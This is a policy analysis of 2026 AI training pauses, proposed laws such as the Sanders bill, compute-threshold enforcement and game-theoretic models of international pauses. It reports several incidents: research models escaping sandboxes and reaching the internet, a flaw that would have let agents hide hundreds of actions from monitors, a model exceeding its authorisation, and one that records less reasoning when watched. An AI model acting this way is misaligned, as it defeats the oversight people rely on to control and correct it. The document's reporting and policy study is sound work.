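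Before the incident, OpenAI already had part of this safeguard, monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but it had not run them on the July tests. When it later ran its current version on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So OpenAI spent some of the pause extending an existing tool to places where it should have been running. This is a fairly good argument for short pauses, because the fix was known and needed weeks of engineering that the company had not done while it was moving at full speed.

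The repairs were incomplete, though. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the model and again stopped training its most capable systems. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

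OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

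In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The model had been due for public release in October. Of all the pauses, this one looks most like ordinary product safety, because the company withheld a product that failed its tests. But a company can still use a shelved model internally, and the July break-in involved a model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

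### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's summer pause covered only some training environments. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped building new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria.

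The second round came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei may extend the delay if the work is not ready by January. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports one further delay, to the full internal deployment of an advanced model, because the company wanted to test and monitor it more thoroughly first. Apart from the waiting period, this is the only one of the eight or nine measures here that holds back a finished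 model inside the company that built it.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on more capable successors, but may still use it for safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants the law to require a much longer waiting period (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

A two-week wait might matter more than a six-week delay, which gains two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model, because the wait applies again with each new AI model and has the most effect when AI is doing much of the research. Lifland estimates that if a 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid automation, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates are medians from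 a model with very wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait lasts, which an experiment by one company may not.

### The releases continued

Both companies kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its summer pause. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post that treats the pauses as mostly publicity, mentions the last three Anthropic models.

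The release dates alone don't prove that. A model that goes on sale in September has finished most of its training well before then, so stopping a training run in August would affect releases months later, if at all. But the dates do show that these pauses did little for anyone worried about the next few months. A business that had asked for time to prepare for Astra's hacking abilities would have gained none from the August pause.

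Anthropic held back a model for much longer earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If he is right about the loss, that delay was a bigger sacrifice than anything in the table. But Anthropic delayed only the release, so the episode provides little evidence about what happens when a company stops training.

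### Why voluntary pauses are fragile

A company can change its own promise to pause. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. It also promised to define each level of risk before it reached the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done everything the original promise required for level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4, though these were less detailed than the 2023 version had promised.

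In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its central promise, to halt new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that the new policy is non-binding and commits Anthropic to "delay" development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, so the first condition may seldom hold. Under this policy, a company in second place with a dangerous model would have no duty to stop.

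Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may just lose its lead to a less careful rival. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and the new policy lets Anthropic avoid pausing in that situation.

A 2025 clause in OpenAI's framework gives it a similar way out when competitors have weaker safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The actual wording, "we may adjust our requirements", comes with conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. In September 2026, it promised to respond to unacceptable risks by "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it could not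 safeguard well enough, but it also decides which risks are unacceptable.

The companies acted better in 2026 than they had promised to. Anthropic paused six months after weakening its pledge, and in November it delayed pretraining although nothing had gone wrong.

The summer's pauses were an easy test, though. Both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, and both stopped some training at roughly the same time, so neither gave its main rival much of an advantage. The timing overlapped because the incidents came close together, not because the companies had agreed to it. No company has stopped alone, for months, with a competitor about to overtake it, which would be a harder test. Anthropic's six-week delay is the nearest case.

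*Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 employees, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of research. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion after its own pause. In the post disclosing that pause, the company asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

Verification is a large part of the problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Outsiders can't verify the 14-day wait either, because the company decides what counts as safety research, which it allows, and what counts as capabilities research, which it does not. A technique that makes a model more reliable could plausibly count as either.

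The best external evidence that the November delay is real comes from securities law, which is unrelated to AI safety. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about the delay on 26 October, listing it among the business risks in the registration document for its share sale. A company can face legal consequences for a false statement in such a document, and for that reason Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something.

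Outside evaluators could do better, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give some of them roughly the access an employee has. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but thinks the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic now also has shareholders, who might object to an expensive pause but so far haven't. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the November announcement. But an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that same day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is very weak evidence of what investors think of delays. It probably means they did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

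### Three older cases

The 1974 moratorium on *recombinant DNA*, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, is the usual example of a voluntary pause that worked. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments. They worried, for instance, that a common gut bacterium might carry a toxin gene or genes from a cancer-causing virus out of the laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made a version of these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

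The way that pause ended does carry over to AI. The biologists agreed in about seven months on which precautions suited which experiments, without having to prove that all gene splicing was safe. AI companies have borrowed the idea. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories. But biologists already knew a good deal about containing bacteria and could also weaken a strain so that it would die outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their containment in July and again in September.

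The social conditions for a pause were also much easier in 1974. The field was small, public money paid for most of it, and nobody had a product to sell. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium ended. A scientist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, a much smaller loss than a frontier developer would face.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new *gain-of-function* research on influenza, SARS and MERS, which could make the viruses deadlier or help them spread more easily. Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories that summer had added urgency to a long-running debate about the research. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let 10 of them continue, some because they helped prepare for the same diseases. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government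 replaced it with a case-by-case review of risky proposals.

Those exemptions are a warning for anyone drafting a limit on AI. The officials named three viruses and a kind of experiment, a far more precise limit than "more powerful than GPT-4", and they still exempted nearly half of the projects. Meeting the condition for ending a pause can also take a long time. The government took three years to agree on a review process for a small field. Bostrom's fear that officials never lift a moratorium did not come true in this case, but the "temporary" pause lasted much longer than six months.

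The government could stop these experiments by withholding grants, and it did not try to stop privately funded research or work in other countries. Withholding grants would have little effect on frontier AI developers, who get most of their money from investors and customers.

Italy's order against ChatGPT is closer in subject but was much narrower. On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the open letter calling for a pause, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for using personal data in training, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

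The regulator used existing law, and OpenAI met its main demands within a month. The regulator had listed specific changes, and OpenAI had a strong reason to make them quickly because it was losing users every day. This part could work elsewhere. A government could use existing law to keep a model off its market until the developer fixes a stated problem.

But the order did nothing to slow development, and people could get round it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, and that the use of tools that hide a user's location rose. If people can get round a ban on one product within days, they could probably get round one country's ban on using a dangerous model too.

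The United States went further in June 2026, when the White House shut down the release of Anthropic's most powerful model, which the company had previously withheld, according to a timeline in The Next Web. That halt did not last either, and new versions of both Fable and Mythos were out by November.

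## Could a single country enforce a pause?

The United States is the obvious test case because most leading developers have their headquarters and staff there. According to Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat cited in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), the Commerce Department had to use an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable temporarily earlier in the year. Those models were finished and publicly known, but to pause training, officials would need a new law and a way of finding out who is training what. They could probably stop the largest training runs for a year or two, but would find it much harder to stop smaller runs and improvements to existing models.

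### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced this bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version generally defines an advanced system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that number every year. The limit is ten times the one Scher and colleagues propose for a treaty. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds their limit but not the bill's.

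During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the limit, and developers could not deploy unreleased systems. Existing products would stay online. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A halt to pretraining alone would let developers keep improving their old base models, but this bill would not, because it also covers modification. Read literally, it would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless lawmakers made an exception.

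The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, with no date set for either. The Department of Homeland Security was running about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was formed mostly from existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit specialists who can earn far more at the companies it regulates. The president could also shorten the pause by filling posts quickly and approving undemanding rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

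After the pause, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They would also need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. They might also have to hand over their technology for the government to destroy. Sanders says the penalties follow those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threat of dissolution may not be credible,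 however, because a prosecutor might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in hospitals and banks. Everyday enforcement would probably rely more on large fines for smaller breaches.

The permanent ban is harder to apply than the pause because it depends on what a system can do. Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Some models already on sale might have met that definition. The sponsors' later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds humans across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

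But the bill also bans "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people, to modify its own functions or to help design biological weapons. Astra writes down less of its reasoning when it is being watched, and a strict regulator could call that deception and ban a product people already use.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written when the sponsors announced the plan, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent, unilateral ban but accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years.

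### Amodei's five principles

Amodei suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most specific. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a company that finished a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

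A required wait between model generations would slow companies only a little while humans still do most of the research, and would slow them most when automation was moving fastest. If AI systems could build a better successor in 30 days, a company could go through 12 generations in a year without a wait. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take 120 days, and the company would get through three. If a successor took nine months to build, the same wait would add at most a third to the time, and probably less, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

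Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, Amodei had also asked for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the others. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers.

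Sanders and Amodei agree on more than the words "ban" and "pacing" suggest. Both want government power to stop a release, outsiders inside the companies, and limits on AI that builds AI. They differ mainly on what happens when testers can't determine whether a model is safe, as with Astra. Under the Sanders bill, the developer would presumably not get approval. Under a power to block, officials would need a reason to act, and an inconclusive test might not be enough.

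Amodei's plan has critics on several sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, doesn't specify who would restrain the officials, and favours established companies that can afford many lawyers. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

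### How much computing is 10²⁵ operations?

The threshold is a total and not a speed, although news reports sometimes confuse the two. Take the H100, a chip from Nvidia that is common in AI data centres. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones in a real training run, since chips spend time waiting for data. Then

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days.

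A developer could reach the limit in 29 days on 10,000 chips, or in a day and a half on 200,000. If a cloud company charged $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $14 million. That is far more than most individuals could pay, but many companies and some universities could afford it.

Such a run is still hard to hide. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, enough to power more than 10,000 American homes. A cluster of 200,000 draws nearly 300 megawatts, and its operator has to make special arrangements with the power company. But a cluster that size could exceed the limit over a weekend, so an inspector who visited monthly would find out too late.

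### Finding and checking the chips

A government would first have to find the large clusters. Nvidia and a few other companies sell most of the chips, so the government could require them to report large sales and buyers to report resales. It could check these records against electricity connections, building permits and satellite images.

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced an earlier bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would restrict only data centres. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a pause to AI development. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly lifted the moratorium, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium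 on AI data centers*. This would be easy to enforce because anyone can see a building site, but companies could go on training in the centres they already have.

Developers can also rent chips, so cloud providers would have to report their largest customers. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but often not what the customer uses them for. The regulator would have to combine the reports, because a developer could rent 2,000 chips from each of five providers. A developer can spread one training run over distant sites, though this slows it down because the chips constantly exchange results.

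The United States has tried part of this before. In 2023, President Joe Biden used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* His order also covered clusters with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the new bill's limit in a month, so the bill's reporting rule would have to cover much smaller clusters than Biden's did. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, calls for a plan to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

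Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips, and check the operators' logs against their reports. They could often tell pretraining from ordinary use, because pretraining keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while answering customers' questions splits into many small, separate jobs. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because during much of it the model produces answers for a computer to grade, which can look a lot like serving customers.

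Amodei wants permanent evaluators inside AI companies to check how they actually train and use their models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. A rule like the 60- to 90-day wait depends almost entirely on these evaluators, because a company's electricity use doesn't reveal whether a new model is helping to design its successor. But a company can keep evaluators out of important rooms and files.

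Employees are the last check on violations, because a large training run involves too many engineers for a company to count on their silence. Some already support the Sanders bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But many employees own shares that would lose value if they reported a breach. A reward could offset that loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

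A domestic pause on big pretraining runs looks enforceable because, to hide one of these runs, a company would have to deceive its chip supplier, its power company, the inspectors and its own staff for weeks. Smaller runs leave far fewer traces, and the runs that matter are likely to get smaller.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the efficiency of their methods triples every year, a developer needs a third as much computing after one year and a ninth after two. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the developer needs a thirty-sixth after two years. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today and assumes the chips stay the same.

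| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold gains | Days on 1,000 chips | Operations needed, sixfold gains | Days on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 289 | 10²⁵ | 289 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 96 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 48 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 32 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 11 | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 |

After two years of sixfold gains, a developer with 1,000 chips could take about a week to build a model that would be illegal to build today. The training run would be allowed if the legal limit had not changed.

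The yearly adjustment in the Sanders bill could fix this in theory. To keep covering the same capability, the secretary would have to lower the limit after two years to about 10²⁴ in the slower case and below 3 × 10²³ in the faster one. Each cut would cover more companies and universities, many of them doing nothing dangerous. It would also make it harder to dismiss a question the investor Ben Horowitz raised in the 2024 debate over thresholds, when he asked what would happen if a model of the forbidden size was the one that could cure cancer.

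A pause would probably slow efficiency gains, because the companies it stopped do much of the research and test new methods on large models. Nobody has measured by how much. It is safest to assume that a compute limit works for a year or two and then must be lowered regularly or replaced with some measure of capability.

### Other ways around a domestic pause

A company can improve a model after pretraining with much less computing. An extra round of training that takes 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the limit, needs about 2,900 chip-days, or three days on 1,000 chips. The Sanders bill forbids this for covered systems, but inspectors would struggle to spot it. The company could also improve the software around the model, or let the model work longer on each problem, without changing the model itself. It could also stay below the limit by training a small model on a large one's answers.

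Internal deployment is another gap. The bill would stop developers from deploying unreleased systems during the pause, but whether that covers use by their own researchers depends on what "deploy" means. After the pause, the approval Roll Call describes applies to *public* deployment. Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI", which would cover the most worrying internal use, though a regulator would still have to decide when a model that writes code counts as building AI. Amodei's waiting period deals with internal use more directly.

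Some models' *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are already public. Anyone can download, copy and change them. A government can stop a company from publishing the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. A student who downloaded a model above the threshold and fine-tuned it would apparently break the same rule as a large laboratory, and almost certainly nobody would notice.

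Companies might also move their training abroad, but Congress can write a law that applies to American companies wherever they operate, and the government can restrict chip exports. A developer would find it hard to move its staff, investors and data centres quickly, so relocation by the present leaders would weaken a pause only gradually. An American pause would apply to foreign companies only in what they do or sell in the United States. Amodei says the American leaders are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed progress by its full length and Chinese companies did not wait, so much depends on checks between countries.

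### Could the companies simply agree to pause?

An agreement among the leading developers would be faster than a law, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to delay new products, customers get less choice, and the agreement can look like a cartel whatever its purpose.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to protect the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. Regulators have that kind of agreement in mind when competitors promise each other to slow development.

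Companies can share safety standards more easily than they can agree on release dates, because common standards often help customers. Each company can also pause on its own. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. A mandatory pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not agreed with each other to pause.

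A law would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and in September one of its managers said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

### The politics in December 2026

President Trump opposes a pause. He told the United Nations in September, speaking of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 includes some national security measures, but it rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out requiring licences for new models before release. The Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, compared a slowdown to "unilateral disarmament," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

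The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June, Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A Pentagon official said companies could give the government 30 days to examine models that might work as weapons, Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reported. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Such commitments do not let anyone order a company to stop, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did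 not sign.

The president's views would matter even if a pause became law, because he would appoint the people who enforce it. The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force this autumn. Its duties include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". But both versions of the Sanders bill expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump, who is in office until January 2029, can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding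 a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Narrower bills have a better chance of passing because members of both parties sponsor them. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It would also require them to report incidents and plan responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending AI oversight bills.

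Amodei's proposals may not attract that kind of support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. A Democratic majority could still hold hearings and demand documents from the companies without the president's signature. It could also attach narrow AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he would find hard to veto.

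## Could rival countries hold each other to a pause?

An American law would not stop Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A long pause therefore needs an international agreement led by the United States and China, which do most frontier development. Both would have to want the agreement and be able to detect cheating by the other early enough to respond.

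### When is a pause in a country's own interest?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a prisoner's dilemma is only one of several forms the race between countries could take. Critics of a pause usually treat this race, like the one between companies, as a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would ruin both countries, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

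The model produces four situations. In *preemption*, both countries race, because each fears the other's head start more than it fears catastrophe. In *trust*, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. In *subversion*, the leading country pauses and the trailing country races to overtake it. In *safe harmony*, a joint pause is the only stable outcome.

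Which situation applies depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control divided by the gain from winning safely. A country will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · q − 1,

and will pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · q − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage (1 means the winner takes everything), s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (85 percent), and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures how much speed a country gains by racing. The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race, with B at 0.75, the lower of the two values Roussel and colleagues plot.

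| C | Equal rivals | Frontrunner with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1 | Trust | Subversion |
| 2 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 3 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

A treaty helps most in the trust case, because inspectors can assure each side that the other has stopped. Inspectors help much less in the subversion case, where the laggard wants to race even when it is certain that the frontrunner has stopped. To get the laggard to stop too, the frontrunner would have to offer it something or threaten it.

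Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody should set C far above 3, so the model implies that governments with that belief would pause, but they haven't. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from the same puzzle. Standard investment theory predicts that people wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could fail catastrophically. Tan explains this as a preemption game.

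The model of Roussel and colleagues also makes pausing look safer than it would be, because a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first. With equal rivals and the numbers above, this happens about 32 percent of the time when the other country races, so a "pause" in the model is closer to careful development than to a halt. Adding more countries would probably shrink the range in which pausing is rational. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

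The stability of a joint pause also depends on whether the danger ends once one side wins the race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, finds that if only the winner's AI matters, a joint pause is the sole stable outcome only when catastrophe is certain. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a joint pause is the sole stable outcome across a range of high probabilities as well.

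### How long would each side have to respond?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause could hold if both countries want it and sign it, but either might secretly carry on. Gan first works out how quickly a follower catches a leader that has stopped.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, the follower catches up after

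T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12 months from a judgment by the AI Futures Project and derived the 81 percent from it, so neither figure was measured.

Slowing down alone can backfire, though. In one simulation, the leading country follows a domestic rule that caps its risk each month. The rule cuts the chance that the country's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent. The trailing country catches up late in the process, when both countries' models are most dangerous.

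With a joint pause, the problem is cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. So a country that cheats and has a chance p of getting caught can expect

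3.2 · (1 − p) + 1.0 · p.

The expected payoff from cheating equals the payoff from complying, 2.5, when the chance of detection, p, is about 32 percent. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time, and few governments would be comfortable with that.

A violation has to be detected before the cheater catches up. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m a month, the chance of catching a violation within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and reaching 32 percent requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Halving the time available therefore doubles the monitoring needed. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and the pause raises it by only 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither country will accept an m above about 0.056. At that limit, w has to be at least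 6.9 months for the chance of detection to reach 32 percent.

Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The visible gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The time needed drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to both countries, and neither would pay for it.

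| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |

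The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the example assumes a planned 36-month pause, findings that are always true, a response with no delay, and 12 months in which to respond if the leader cheats. The model also treats even a brief lead by the follower as decisive, although in the same example the leader would restart and still finish first.

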